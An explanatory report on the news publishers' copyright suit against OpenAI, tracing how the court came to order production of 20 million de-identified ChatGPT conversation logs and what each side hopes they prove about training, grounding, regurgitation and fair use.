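# What news publishers seek to prove with ChatGPT logs in the OpenAI copyright case

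## The lawsuit, the chat logs and the law in outline

The New York Times and four other news publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan. Several of the suits also name Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor. The publishers accuse the companies of copying millions of articles, without permission, to build products that compete with news sites. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that the copying was fair use, a defence in US law that permits some copying without a licence. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of the public's conversations with ChatGPT, after removing details that could identify the users. Experts for both sides have searched the conversations, and the sides disagree about what they prove.

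### The publishers and the joined cases

The Times sued first, in December 2023. Three more suits followed in 2024: one from The Intercept, one from a group of newspapers that includes the New York Daily News, and one from the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), which runs Mother Jones and Reveal. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, lists seven other papers in the Daily News group: the Mercury News, the Orange County Register, the Sun-Sentinel, the Orlando Sentinel, the Denver Post, the Chicago Tribune and the Pioneer Press. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag, IGN, Mashable and Everyday Health, sued last, on 24 April 2025, over content from more than 45 properties. In court papers, the five are together called the news plaintiffs.

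The publishers make money in different ways. The Times earns its money from subscriptions, advertising, licensing and affiliate links, The Intercept takes contributions from members, and Ziff Davis depends heavily on advertising. If a reader gets an answer from ChatGPT and skips the website, one publisher could therefore lose a subscription, while another could lose only the advertising revenue from a single page.

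The news plaintiffs accuse the companies of copying more than 10.8 million articles, by OpenAI's count. Lawyers call these articles the asserted works. Of these, 6,030,928 are from The Times, published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI also says that the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the total to its training data.

Book authors and a YouTube creator had also sued, and by early 2025 twelve cases were pending in New York and California. In its *Transfer Order* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a panel of federal judges, brought the twelve together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, under the number 25-md-3143. It did so because every suit would need much the same evidence about how OpenAI built and trained its models. OpenAI had asked for a court in northern California, but eight of the twelve cases were already in New York. Ziff Davis's suit joined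 them later. The arrangement covers only the stage before trial, and each suit keeps its own complaint and claims.

The authors complain mainly that OpenAI trained on their books. The news publishers also object to what the chatbots write in reply to users, which is why the chat logs matter so much to their cases. The Intercept began with a narrower claim, that OpenAI had stripped author names, titles and copyright notices from its articles. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids removing this information in some circumstances.

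Judge Stein decides the main questions in the case. *Order Referring Cases to a Magistrate Judge* (Stein, 2025) gave scheduling, settlement and discovery to a magistrate judge, a judicial officer who runs much of a case before trial. Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A party that objects to a discovery order by the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, can ask Judge Stein to set it aside. OpenAI challenged her order on the chat logs, and Judge Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026.

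### What a chat log holds and what it lacks

An output log is the stored record of what a user typed and what the model wrote back in one ChatGPT conversation. In its December 2025 objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) described each of the 20 million conversations in the sample as several pairs of prompts and outputs. The sample therefore holds many more than 20 million replies, and to interpret a rate drawn from it, readers need to know whether the expert divided by conversations or by replies.

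OpenAI compresses each ChatGPT conversation before putting it into long-term storage, leaving only a little information, such as the date, visible. OpenAI said its engineers would have to decompress and process billions of conversations to find every chat in which someone mentioned The New York Times. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample and draw statistical conclusions about the rest.

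OpenAI had to de-identify the sample before handing it over by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. The company objected to the order mainly because this process leaves the substance of the conversations in place, such as a user's description of their debts or immigration status.

Logs alone also cannot settle several of the hardest questions in the case, because each log ends with the last reply. It cannot show whether the user then opened the Times's website, already paid for a subscription, or would have looked the matter up on a news site if ChatGPT did not exist. An expert who wants to know whether chatbots take readers away from publishers must combine the logs with another source, such as records of web visits, or infer it from what users asked for.

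A log also doesn't show which articles a model learned from, except in the rare case where a reply repeats one closely enough to identify the source. The sample covers only consumer ChatGPT, not Microsoft's Copilot or the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

### Training, grounding and output

The publishers allege that OpenAI copied articles to train its models, that OpenAI and Microsoft copy articles again while their chatbots are answering questions, which engineers call grounding, and that the chatbots show users text that belongs to the publishers. The New York Times (2026) alleges all three in the June 2026 version of its complaint. It says that the models were built by copying millions of its articles, that answers draw on Microsoft's Bing search index, and that replies recite its articles verbatim or closely summarise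 them. In their September 2026 motion, the publishers divide the process into five stages. PPC Land lists four of them as acquisition, training, grounding and outputs, and notes that the description of the fifth is redacted.

Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns from a very large body of text. According to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which drew on the parties' papers, the developer stores encoded copies of the training works in computer memory, then repeatedly passes them through the model with some words hidden. Each time, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions come closer to the hidden words. The panel gives GPT-4's parameter count as about 1.76 trillion. OpenAI says the parameters hold broad patterns of language and facts about the world, while the Times says the models contain copies of its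 articles.

Most of the training text came from the open web. OpenAI's lawyers say in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company wanted broad and varied text and did not single out news. It used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's index of billions of web pages, along with datasets of its own, and both included some news articles. The Times alleges that OpenAI gave its articles particular weight. The publishers also point to the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007 that did not come from the open web. OpenAI obtained it under a licence that, according to PPC Land, allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

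Grounding happens much later, after a user asks something. The system fetches text from the web and bases its answer on that text. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and OpenAI's lawyers call the ChatGPT feature that does it Browse. OpenAI added Browse in early 2023 because the original ChatGPT had no information about events after its training text ended.

For example, on 26 September 2024 a user asked ChatGPT when Hurricane Helene was expected to make landfall. OpenAI later reproduced the exchange in its brief.

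If ChatGPT had had no web access that day, it would have had only its parameters to work from, and its training text would have ended before the storm formed. It could have explained what landfall means, described earlier hurricanes, or made a confident guess. A later model, trained on text that runs past September 2024, could give the time and place from its parameters alone, with no source to link to. Any copying of news articles behind that answer would have happened during training, before the user asked the question.

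With Browse switched on, the answer comes about in steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a search query and adds context. In an example from OpenAI, "when does MoMA open today" becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". The Helene question would turn into the storm's name, the word "landfall" and a date, or something close to that.
2. The query goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links with short snippets of text.
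3. ChatGPT picks the pages that look useful and requests their content from the websites.
4. From each page it receives, Browse takes a limited excerpt. The user does not see these excerpts.
5. The model combines facts from several excerpts into a written answer and adds links to the pages.

Copies can arise at more than one of these steps. According to OpenAI, in more than 96% of the instances where the publishers say Browse copied an article, ChatGPT used only the Bing snippet and never requested the page from the publisher's website. The remaining few per cent could still be a great many pages, because the service handles hundreds of millions of conversations a month.

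OpenAI has a second defence for Browse that it does not offer for training. A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists what automated visitors may not open. In March 2023, OpenAI announced the name under which Browse would visit websites and promised to respect these files. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April 2023, but the paper did not block Browse until nearly a year later. OpenAI argues that a publisher that knew how to refuse and did not had in effect given permission, which lawyers call an implied licence. Even if Judge Stein accepts this argument, it covers only copies that Browse made before each publisher blocked it.

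Output, the last of the three acts, can follow from either of the others. A model may repeat a passage from its training text word for word or nearly so, which both sides call regurgitation, or it may repeat wording from a page that Browse has just fetched. But a model can also train on an article without ever reproducing a line of it, and Browse can copy a page and report only one fact from it, such as the time of a storm. A court may therefore find one act lawful and another unlawful. The logs are much better evidence of what ChatGPT showed its users than of what went into its training.

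### Fair use, and who owns the news

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. OpenAI opens its brief with this principle. Its lawyers write that the publishers cannot stop ChatGPT from telling users that Gustavo Dudamel will direct the New York Philharmonic, that the Dow reached 54,744 on 5 August 2026, or that the battery of the new iPhone lasts 24 hours and 31 minutes. Someone has to run a test to produce a fact like the battery figure, but the US Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that hard work in gathering facts does not create ownership of them.

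A ChatGPT reply can give the hour of Hurricane Helene's landfall without copying anything that copyright protects, but a reply that reprints a reporter's paragraphs about the storm copies protected writing. The publishers also complain about close summaries, which fall between the two. OpenAI cites a 2025 opinion in which Judge Stein held that two works are not legally similar when they share only facts and ideas. The opinion helps OpenAI defend summaries that keep to the facts, but it does not settle whether a summary that follows an article's structure and phrasing infringes copyright.

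Although facts are free to use, copyright protects the text of an article that reports them. A computer has to copy that text before it can extract a fact such as a landfall time, and training also copies protected text. OpenAI needs fair use to cover both kinds of copying, and judges assess fair use by four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act.

The first is the purpose of the copying. A use that does something new with the work, which judges call transformative, is more likely to count as fair use than one that serves the same purpose as the original. A commercial purpose weighs against the copier. OpenAI says it used articles to teach a model language so that the model could write new text. The Times says building a product that substitutes for the newspaper is not transformative.

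The second factor is the nature of the work. Factual writing gets less protection than fiction, so OpenAI singles out a list of sports results from July 1941 and a report of Colorado snow totals. The Times emphasizes its investigations, criticism and opinion columns, whose value depends more on the writing.

The third factor is how much the copier took relative to what the purpose required. Training used whole articles. OpenAI argues that the amount that reaches the public matters more than the amount copied inside its computers. It relies on the 2015 *Google Books* decision, in which the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Stein, allowed Google to scan entire books and show searchers small extracts.

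The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original. Harm counts when people use the copy in place of the work, or when the copying damages the work's value in some other way that copyright protects. Under *Google Books*, which OpenAI relies on heavily, copyright generally does not protect against a sale lost because an extract supplied a bare fact. The publishers therefore have to explain why a reader who got the news from ChatGPT used it in place of their protected writing, and not merely as a source of the facts.

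The burden of proof affects how to read the logs. The publishers must show that the defendants copied their works. The defendants must then establish fair use, which the publishers argue includes proving the absence of harm to existing and potential markets. OpenAI faults the publishers' experts for offering no measurements of their own to show that ChatGPT reduced traffic to news sites. If the publishers are right about the burden, a gap in the evidence on market harm hurts OpenAI more than the publishers.

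Several outsiders have urged Judge Stein to consider the acts separately. According to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein, the US government, which supports OpenAI, argues that courts should assess fair use one use at a time and keep internal training apart from public outputs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It considers training the models probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Such a split ruling would make the evidence about individual replies more important, both for liability and for the separate rules on damages.

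### Where the case stands in December 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Judge Stein on 4 September 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, and no decision on those motions had appeared by 5 December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November. In the parallel authors' case, the written arguments were complete by late November but a hearing had yet to be scheduled, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). A lower court had dismissed a related suit against OpenAI over the removal of copyright notices in 2024, but the Second Circuit revived it on 4 December. Raw Story (2026), the news site that brought the suit, acknowledges that the appeals court did not decide the merits. The decision leaves the fair use question with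 Judge Stein.

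## What the news publishers expected the logs to show

### Exhibit J and the "rare bug"

When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached Exhibit J, a collection of examples in which the company's GPT-4 model repeats Times articles almost word for word. In one, the model recites part of a 2019 investigation into predatory lending to New York taxi drivers. In another, it recites a 2012 series on how Apple and other technology companies moved work abroad. The Times says that the exhibit contains scores more examples, and that the model produced the taxi text "with minimal prompting". It argues that a model can recite long passages only if its parameters contain a copy of them. On that view, each example shows both that OpenAI trained on the article and that the model still contains a copy.

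OpenAI answered within two weeks, in a post of 8 January 2024 that called regurgitation "a rare bug" and said the Times had manipulated its prompts to extract the articles. The News Plaintiffs (2026) quote the post in a motion for sanctions.

OpenAI's objection to the prompts had some merit. A language model predicts which words come next, so a prompt that already contains a few sentences of an article pushes the model to continue it, and few ordinary readers would type such a prompt. An exhibit that shows only successes also leaves out how many attempts failed. A hundred recitations could come from two hundred attempts, which would mean the model repeats articles readily, or from fifty thousand, which would mean it hardly ever does.

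The two sides were still arguing about this more than two years later. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to make the plaintiffs hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). It also wanted to question under oath the expert consultant who had worked on the exhibit. It is unclear whether she agreed. Soon after the Times sued, OpenAI had searched its API records for the exchanges, according to the News Plaintiffs, whose public brief blacks out the testimony about that search. OpenAI's decision to search there suggests that the exchanges came through the API and not the ChatGPT app. If so, the 20 million sample, which covers only consumer ChatGPT, could not contain them.

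Even a contrived prompt proves something, because the model has to get the article's text from somewhere. But Exhibit J cannot show that any member of the public ever received a Times article from ChatGPT, and the publishers' claims about outputs and lost readers depend on that. Ordinary users' chats could show it. Neither side wrote those prompts, and hardly any of the users can have been thinking about the lawsuit. If they had also received long passages of Times journalism, OpenAI could no longer blame the Times's testing. The publishers were taking a risk, because logs with almost no such passages would make OpenAI's description of the problem as a "rare bug" seem fair.

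### From chats about the Times to a sample of everything

On 23 January 2024, four weeks after suing, the Times wrote to OpenAI asking it to keep records of users' requests and behaviour. It also asked the company to keep any output that repeated or summarised training material or contained "hallucinations", which are falsehoods presented as fact.

Formal requests for output data followed in May and June 2024. At that stage, The Times asked to inspect only chat logs "related to The Times's Content", with each user's question paired with the reply.

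OpenAI's lawyer told the court in June 2025 that the chats had to be sampled because they were "not something that can be searched". The publishers now say this was untrue and that OpenAI had search tools all along, which is one of the grounds for their sanctions motion. At the time, they and the court relied on OpenAI's account, so the publishers' request became one for a random sample of all ChatGPT conversations. Such a sample was bound to consist mostly of chats that had nothing to do with news, whereas a search for Times content would have returned mostly relevant ones.

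In her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 16 May 2025, Judge Wang wrote that the relevance of the logs as a whole was "not in dispute". The sides argued about how many the publishers should get. In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, to November 2024. OpenAI objected that each additional record required more computing and engineering work, and offered 20 million. Its lawyer had earlier pointed her to a suit by music publishers against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in which the court had decided on five million.

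The publishers wanted more logs because a sample of 20 million conversations might contain too few copied passages for detailed analysis. If one conversation in 100,000 repeated a passage from a news article, the sample would contain about 200 such conversations, or roughly eight for each of the 24 months. That would be enough to estimate an overall rate, but too few to show reliably whether the rate rose when OpenAI released a new model, or to learn much about a small publisher such as The Intercept. A sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200, or 50 a month.

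The publishers accepted the 20 million logs anyway. They describe this as "an initial step" that let them begin work, and reserved the right to ask for more. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* also reports this reservation, citing Judge Stein's order. OpenAI then declined to hand over all 20 million and offered to search them for relevant chats instead, and the publishers went back to court in October 2025.

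In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating books and news articles, so they might show how ChatGPT behaved without it. But the publishers say that none of them include chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so the 20 million sample remains their main evidence on grounding.

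### What each claim needed from a log

The publishers hoped to find several kinds of conversation, and each has to contain different things to count as proof.

The simplest evidence is an answer that repeats an article. The reply must contain a run of words that matches a work the publishers are suing over and is too long to be a coincidence or a stock phrase. The user's prompt also matters, because someone who pastes in a Times column and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling will get most of the column back, which isn't evidence that the model memorised it. A matching reply may also help with the DMCA claim if it leaves out the reporter's byline.

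To prove copying through Browse, the publishers would also need the log to show which pages ChatGPT fetched, so that an expert could compare the answer with the article. To rule out memorised text, the Times chose articles for its complaint that were published after April 2023, when the training text of the latest GPT-4 model ended. ChatGPT with Browse reproduced the first two paragraphs of one of them, a May 2023 report about a woman shoved against a moving subway train.

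Close paraphrase is harder to prove than repetition, because shared facts alone do not count as copying. The publishers would want replies that also follow the writer's selection, order and phrasing. The Times's best example involves Wirecutter, its product review site. When asked about kitchen scales, ChatGPT gave all four of Wirecutter's picks and explained them in language that the Times says came largely from the article. Wirecutter earns most of its money from commissions when readers click through to a shop, and a user who already has the picks and explanations has little reason to visit the site.

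The user's words are the best evidence for the paywall claim. The complaint includes a chat in which someone says they have been "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", the Times's 2012 account of an avalanche, and ChatGPT supplies several paragraphs of it. A log like that shows why the user wanted the text, what they asked for and what ChatGPT gave them. At a hearing in January 2025, Judge Wang had imagined a similar situation, in which a user gets round the paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats.

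Most users are unlikely to say why they want ChatGPT to give them an article. A user might paste a link and ask what the article says, and the log would not record whether they could have opened it themselves. The Times lets registered readers see a limited number of articles free, so a link that works for one person may be blocked for another. The Times predicted in its complaint that if people can get its journalism through ChatGPT without paying, "many will likely do so". The publishers needed the logs to count how many people had done this.

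The publishers' broadest claim is that people get their news from ChatGPT. A log can support this claim without containing any copied sentence, if the user asks a question that a news site would have answered and the reply is full enough that the user could stop there. The Times argues that links to the source do little to help and may even hurt, because readers who see the Times credited are more willing to trust the summary and not click. Each such chat is weak evidence by itself, but the publishers believed that a large number of them would show that ChatGPT serves as a substitute for a newspaper. When OpenAI fought the order to produce the sample, the News Plaintiffs (2025) told Judge Wang that OpenAI was trying to hide evidence that its products are "substitutive" for the works it had copied.

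In the last kind of chat, the chatbot credits a newspaper with something it never published. The publishers' letter of 15 October 2025 raised these false attributions alongside copied news, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20 million ChatGPT output records, news outlets say* (2025). In one of several examples in the complaint, a GPT model invented a January 2020 Times article linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. In another, Microsoft's Bing Chat was given a link to a Times piece on healthy eating and listed 15 foods that the piece supposedly recommended, but 12 of them, including red wine, were not in it. Proving such a case requires a log that includes the newspaper's name and a check of the newspaper's archive to confirm that it ran no such story.

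These errors mattered most to the Times's claim that OpenAI had tarnished its trademarks by attaching the newspaper's name to bad information. The Times dropped that claim on 25 June 2026. It still alleges that false attributions damage its business, but they now matter less to its case than copied text does.

### Why they wanted the chats that never mention a newspaper

OpenAI had called regurgitation rare, and an expert can test that only by dividing the number of chats with copied text by the number of all chats. The total has to include chats that are not evidence of copying, such as those about a cover letter or a broken washing machine. A search for the publishers' names might have been enough to find a few vivid examples, but it would not have provided that total. OpenAI told the court that the publishers had in effect conceded that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant. The News Plaintiffs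 called this "simply false".

They answered with OpenAI's own research, which they said suggests that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. In its reply two days later, OpenAI (2025) cited *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues. The publishers cover all those subjects (the Times has a recipe service, and Ziff Davis reviews products), but so do thousands of other websites, and a recipe from ChatGPT may not draw on any plaintiff's work. The figure, as the publishers state it, is also a share of users, so someone who once looked up a pancake recipe counts as much as someone who follows a war through ChatGPT every day. It gave the publishers a good reason to examine the logs but could not replace them as evidence.

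A search for names would also miss much of the copying. The avalanche passage from "Snow Fall" never mentions The New York Times. If a user had asked for it by its subject and ChatGPT had replied with only the text, a search for the paper's name would have missed the chat. The publishers own dozens of titles, and users may not know or care which one a sentence came from. A better method compares the replies with the articles themselves and looks for shared strings of consecutive words, which engineers call n-grams. In a May 2025 declaration, OpenAI's engineer Vincent Monaco said the company would have to build this kind of search at great cost. An n-gram search finds repeated text well but misses a paraphrase that changes every few words. Finding those takes a closer comparison, by a person or by another model.

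The publishers also needed entire conversations because a user could draw out a whole article one paragraph at a time. In the kitchen-scale exchange, ChatGPT first summarised Wirecutter's picks and then, when asked, supplied the article's opening sentence. No single reply would show much copying, and a prompt such as "what comes next?" makes sense only alongside the earlier messages.

The full sample also matters for fair use, because OpenAI's defense relies on describing ChatGPT as a tool for writing new text. Chats selected for mentioning a newspaper could not confirm or refute that description, since they would leave out nearly everything else people do with ChatGPT. With the full sample, the publishers' experts could sort the conversations by purpose and see how many people use ChatGPT to look up things they might have read on a news site. OpenAI's experts could count the essays, computer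 code and cover letters in the same logs.

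## Why OpenAI resisted and why the judges ordered all the logs produced

In August 2025, the publishers chose the 20 million conversations from a list that showed little more than dates, and OpenAI began decompressing and de-identifying them. About two months later, on 14 October, the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to handing over the whole sample. OpenAI refused, and the next day the publishers filed a motion saying that it had "reneged" on an agreement. OpenAI says that no such agreement existed and that it had only offered a sample in which the parties could search for relevant chats.

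### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI mainly argued that its users are not parties to the case and would have no chance to object before the publishers' lawyers and experts read their chats. Users ask ChatGPT for help with letters to their partners, trading strategies and medical problems. Two OpenAI witnesses confirmed under oath that de-identification would leave the substance of the chats in place.

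A determined reader can also sometimes identify the author of a chat after the name has been removed. In its first objection to Judge Stein, on 24 November, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of America Online (AOL), which in 2006 released the search queries of 650,000 users with their names removed. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. The comparison is imperfect because AOL released its data to the public, while a court order would limit who could see the ChatGPT logs.

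OpenAI also accused the Times of a double standard. It had asked for 82,150 logs of the Times's use of OpenAI's models through a tool called ChatExplorer. The Times objected that the request was disproportionate and that the logs could contain reporters' confidential material, and Judge Wang declined to order the newspaper to produce them. OpenAI asked why the Times's chats deserved more protection than those of users who had nothing to do with the case. One possible answer is that OpenAI's fair use defence depends on how the public uses ChatGPT, while the publishers' claims depend much less on how Times staff use it. OpenAI disagrees, arguing that the Times's logs undercut the newspaper's claim that the models harm journalism.

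OpenAI's other main objection was that nearly all of the logs were irrelevant. It claimed that the publishers had conceded this for more than 99.99% of them. The claim rested on an estimate from July 2025, when the publishers were asking for 120 million conversations, and they and their expert predicted that between 0.001% and 0.006% would contain relevant material. In the sample of 20 million, that range amounts to 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, while OpenAI's figure allows for up to 2,000. The publishers made the estimate before anyone had examined the sample, to argue about how large it should be.

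In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) also rejected the publishers' rival figure of 14% to 24%. The company wrote that the range includes users who ask how to poach an egg, and that even this figure would leave up to 86% of the logs irrelevant.

OpenAI also pointed out that the publishers had formally requested only chats "related to" their content, and argued that a court could not order a party to produce more than its opponent had requested. In its request for reconsideration, quoted in *Ars Technica*'s *OpenAI slams court order* (2025), OpenAI called the ruling "a dangerous precedent" that would let anyone who sues an AI company demand tens of millions of conversations. It said no court would let people suing Google dig through the emails of millions of Gmail users.

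Some outsiders doubted OpenAI's concern for privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025) that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. That criticism may be fair, but it does not answer the privacy objection to producing the logs, because a user can accept that OpenAI stores a chat and still not want a newspaper's lawyers to read it.

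### The proposal to search the sample

OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the matches. It filed the plan on 30 October 2025 as a table that quoted each kind of output the publishers' expert wanted to study and gave a method for finding or counting it.

OpenAI would use keywords and n-gram matching to find copied text, and would give the publishers the matching conversations under confidentiality rules. It would sort the rest with classifiers, programs that assign conversations to categories such as requests for news or help with writing. The publishers could use the results to study how people use ChatGPT, but could not read those conversations.

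Suppose one ChatGPT reply repeated two sentences from a Denver Post story. An n-gram search would probably find it, and the publishers would receive the conversation. If another user asked for the day's news from Denver and got a summary in different words, a classifier might count that chat as news, but the publishers could not check whether the summary followed the Post's story closely or only gave the same facts.

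The methods were familiar to the parties, who had already used n-gram searches on OpenAI's training data. In May 2025, Judge Wang had also told them to use classifiers to study the API logs without reading private text. The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking, which the law protects as "work product". This was a weak reason to refuse, since lawyers routinely exchange lists of search terms and the parties had done so in this case.

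The publishers had a better reason to worry about who would run the searches. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete or to test its own theories. Under OpenAI's plan, the publishers would have depended on the defendant's software to measure how often people used ChatGPT for news, one of the facts in dispute. If they suspected that a classifier had mislabelled many chats, they could not have checked its labels against the text.

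### Judge Wang's first order and the Anthropic case

Judge Wang granted the publishers' motion in a two-page order on 7 November 2025. She did not decide whether OpenAI had earlier agreed to hand over all the logs, because she found it appropriate to order all of them produced either way. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why privacy would not be adequately protected by its "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs and the court's protective order, which restricts how the parties may use and share confidential evidence. She gave OpenAI until 14 November, or seven days after it finished de-identifying the logs, to produce them.

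Judge Wang did not explain why the publishers needed chats that contained none of their text. Her only other reason was a comparison with *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit in California. OpenAI had relied on that case when the two sides argued about the size of the sample, so she asked why it should not also guide the decision on whether to hand the sample over.

The California court had dealt with Claude's logs in stages. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of Claude's prompts and outputs, with each output linked to its prompt. She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months of records it was drawn from. In May, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) set the sample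 at five million prompt-output pairs. An August order covered how the music publishers would receive and review them.

OpenAI had cited the case for its use of Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate how large a random sample must be. The formula is n = z²p(1 − p)/e², where n is the sample size, p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Rarer events require larger samples for the same relative precision. To estimate a rate of 0.006% to within a tenth of its value, an expert would need about 6.4 million conversations. A rate of 0.001% would require about 38 million. The formula can be used to calculate a sample size, but not to decide whether the other side may read all the records.

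OpenAI argued that Judge Wang had misread the California case. It wrote in its briefs that Anthropic had volunteered to produce the five million pairs without filtering them for relevance, so Judge Van Keulen never had to decide whether she could force Anthropic to do so. OpenAI also said it had no chance to make this point earlier, because the publishers first used the case this way in a brief filed at the same time as OpenAI's own.

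OpenAI was largely right about this. The sentence that Judge Wang quoted from the August order concerns the music publishers' "need for privacy and effectiveness in reviewing" the sample, not the privacy of Claude's users. Anthropic's sample was also smaller, with five million single exchanges compared with OpenAI's 20 million conversations, most of which had several exchanges. *Concord* shows that a chatbot company can hand over a large unfiltered sample, but it only weakly supports ordering an unwilling company to do so.

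### The December ruling on relevance

OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider. She refused on 3 December 2025, and this time she explained why the whole sample was relevant. She said conversations that reproduced the publishers' work, in whole or in part, could help decide whether ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright, and those showing "other user activity" could help decide OpenAI's defences. She also found the logs relevant to damages and to market harm, the fourth fair use factor.

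Even a chat that reproduces no newspaper text can matter to that factor, because a user who asks ChatGPT what the city council decided last night may have less reason to open the local paper. Andrew Lee explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) that logs from a broad range of queries could reveal whether ChatGPT's answers compete with or replace the publishers' work. For discovery, it was enough that the logs could help determine whether a visit lost this way counts as harm under copyright law. Judge Wang did not have to decide that question.

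Other chats, such as one about a spreadsheet error, could support OpenAI's argument that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' articles. If OpenAI could make that argument without producing the chats, the publishers would have little way to test it.

OpenAI came close to accepting this. In November it had complained that the publishers had not shown that the unrelated chats were relevant to their infringement claim. In its updated brief of 10 December, it acknowledged that its defences depend at least in part on how people generally use ChatGPT, and described the remaining logs as at most "generally relevant". It now put more weight on proportionality. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* explains that evidence must be both relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge weighs its likely benefit against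 the burden of producing it. OpenAI argued that the unrelated chats would add little that classifiers could not show, and that producing them would seriously harm users' privacy.

### The December ruling on privacy

Judge Wang called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but found that producing the logs would burden them only minimally, given three protections. The sample contained at most one in 500 of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI stores, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and the protective order limited what the publishers could do with the logs.

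OpenAI objected to each of these protections. It argued that the small sample was "cold comfort" to people whose chats were in it, that de-identification left private details in place, and that a protective order could not change the fact that the publishers' lawyers and experts had read the chats. The protections reduce the chance of further harm, but they do not keep the chats private. Someone who described an illness to ChatGPT might object to any stranger reading the description, even one who could not identify the writer or pass it on.

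The two sides also disagreed about *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case from the same court about a weight-loss app. The judge in that case made the plaintiffs use search terms because most of the chats they wanted were irrelevant and highly personal. Judge Wang found the OpenAI case different because all 20 million ChatGPT logs had some bearing on fair use. OpenAI replied that the Noom chats had at least come from people whom the lawsuit might represent, while almost all of the ChatGPT users were outsiders to the lawsuit.

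She also asked why OpenAI would de-identify all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to hand them all over. OpenAI said it always de-identifies conversations before analysing what users have written, and had done so with a million messages for its own research.

The day after this ruling, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the book authors who are also suing it. She paused production to the authors so that OpenAI could object, but refused to pause production to the news publishers. She wrote that filing objections does not excuse a party from obeying a discovery order, according to MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates* (2025).

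### Judge Stein's review

OpenAI then needed Judge Stein to overrule Judge Wang. Under the federal rules, a district judge may set aside a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is "clearly erroneous or contrary to law". An order is clearly erroneous if the reviewing judge is firmly convinced that the magistrate judge made a mistake, and contrary to law if the magistrate judge ignored or misapplied a statute, precedent or rule of procedure. Judge Stein therefore had to decide only whether Judge Wang had been entitled to reject OpenAI's search plan, not whether he would have preferred it.

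The standard is hard to meet, but OpenAI has since met it. Law360 (2026) reported on 6 February 2026 that a New York federal judge had used those same words to set aside an order about the messages of OpenAI's in-house lawyers on deleted training datasets.

Judge Stein ruled against OpenAI over the chat logs on 5 January 2026. He agreed that logs containing none of the publishers' text could be relevant to fair use, and found that Judge Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the need for the evidence. He cited the same three protections.

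OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a binding 2010 decision of the Second Circuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, was suing the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam and others. Judge Gerard Lynch's opinion explains that prosecutors in a parallel criminal case had given the defendants thousands of wiretapped conversations, and a trial judge ordered the defendants to pass the recordings on to the SEC. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have limited the order to relevant conversations, because the recordings included hundreds of innocent people. It also said a protective order was not enough, since the SEC would still hear the calls.

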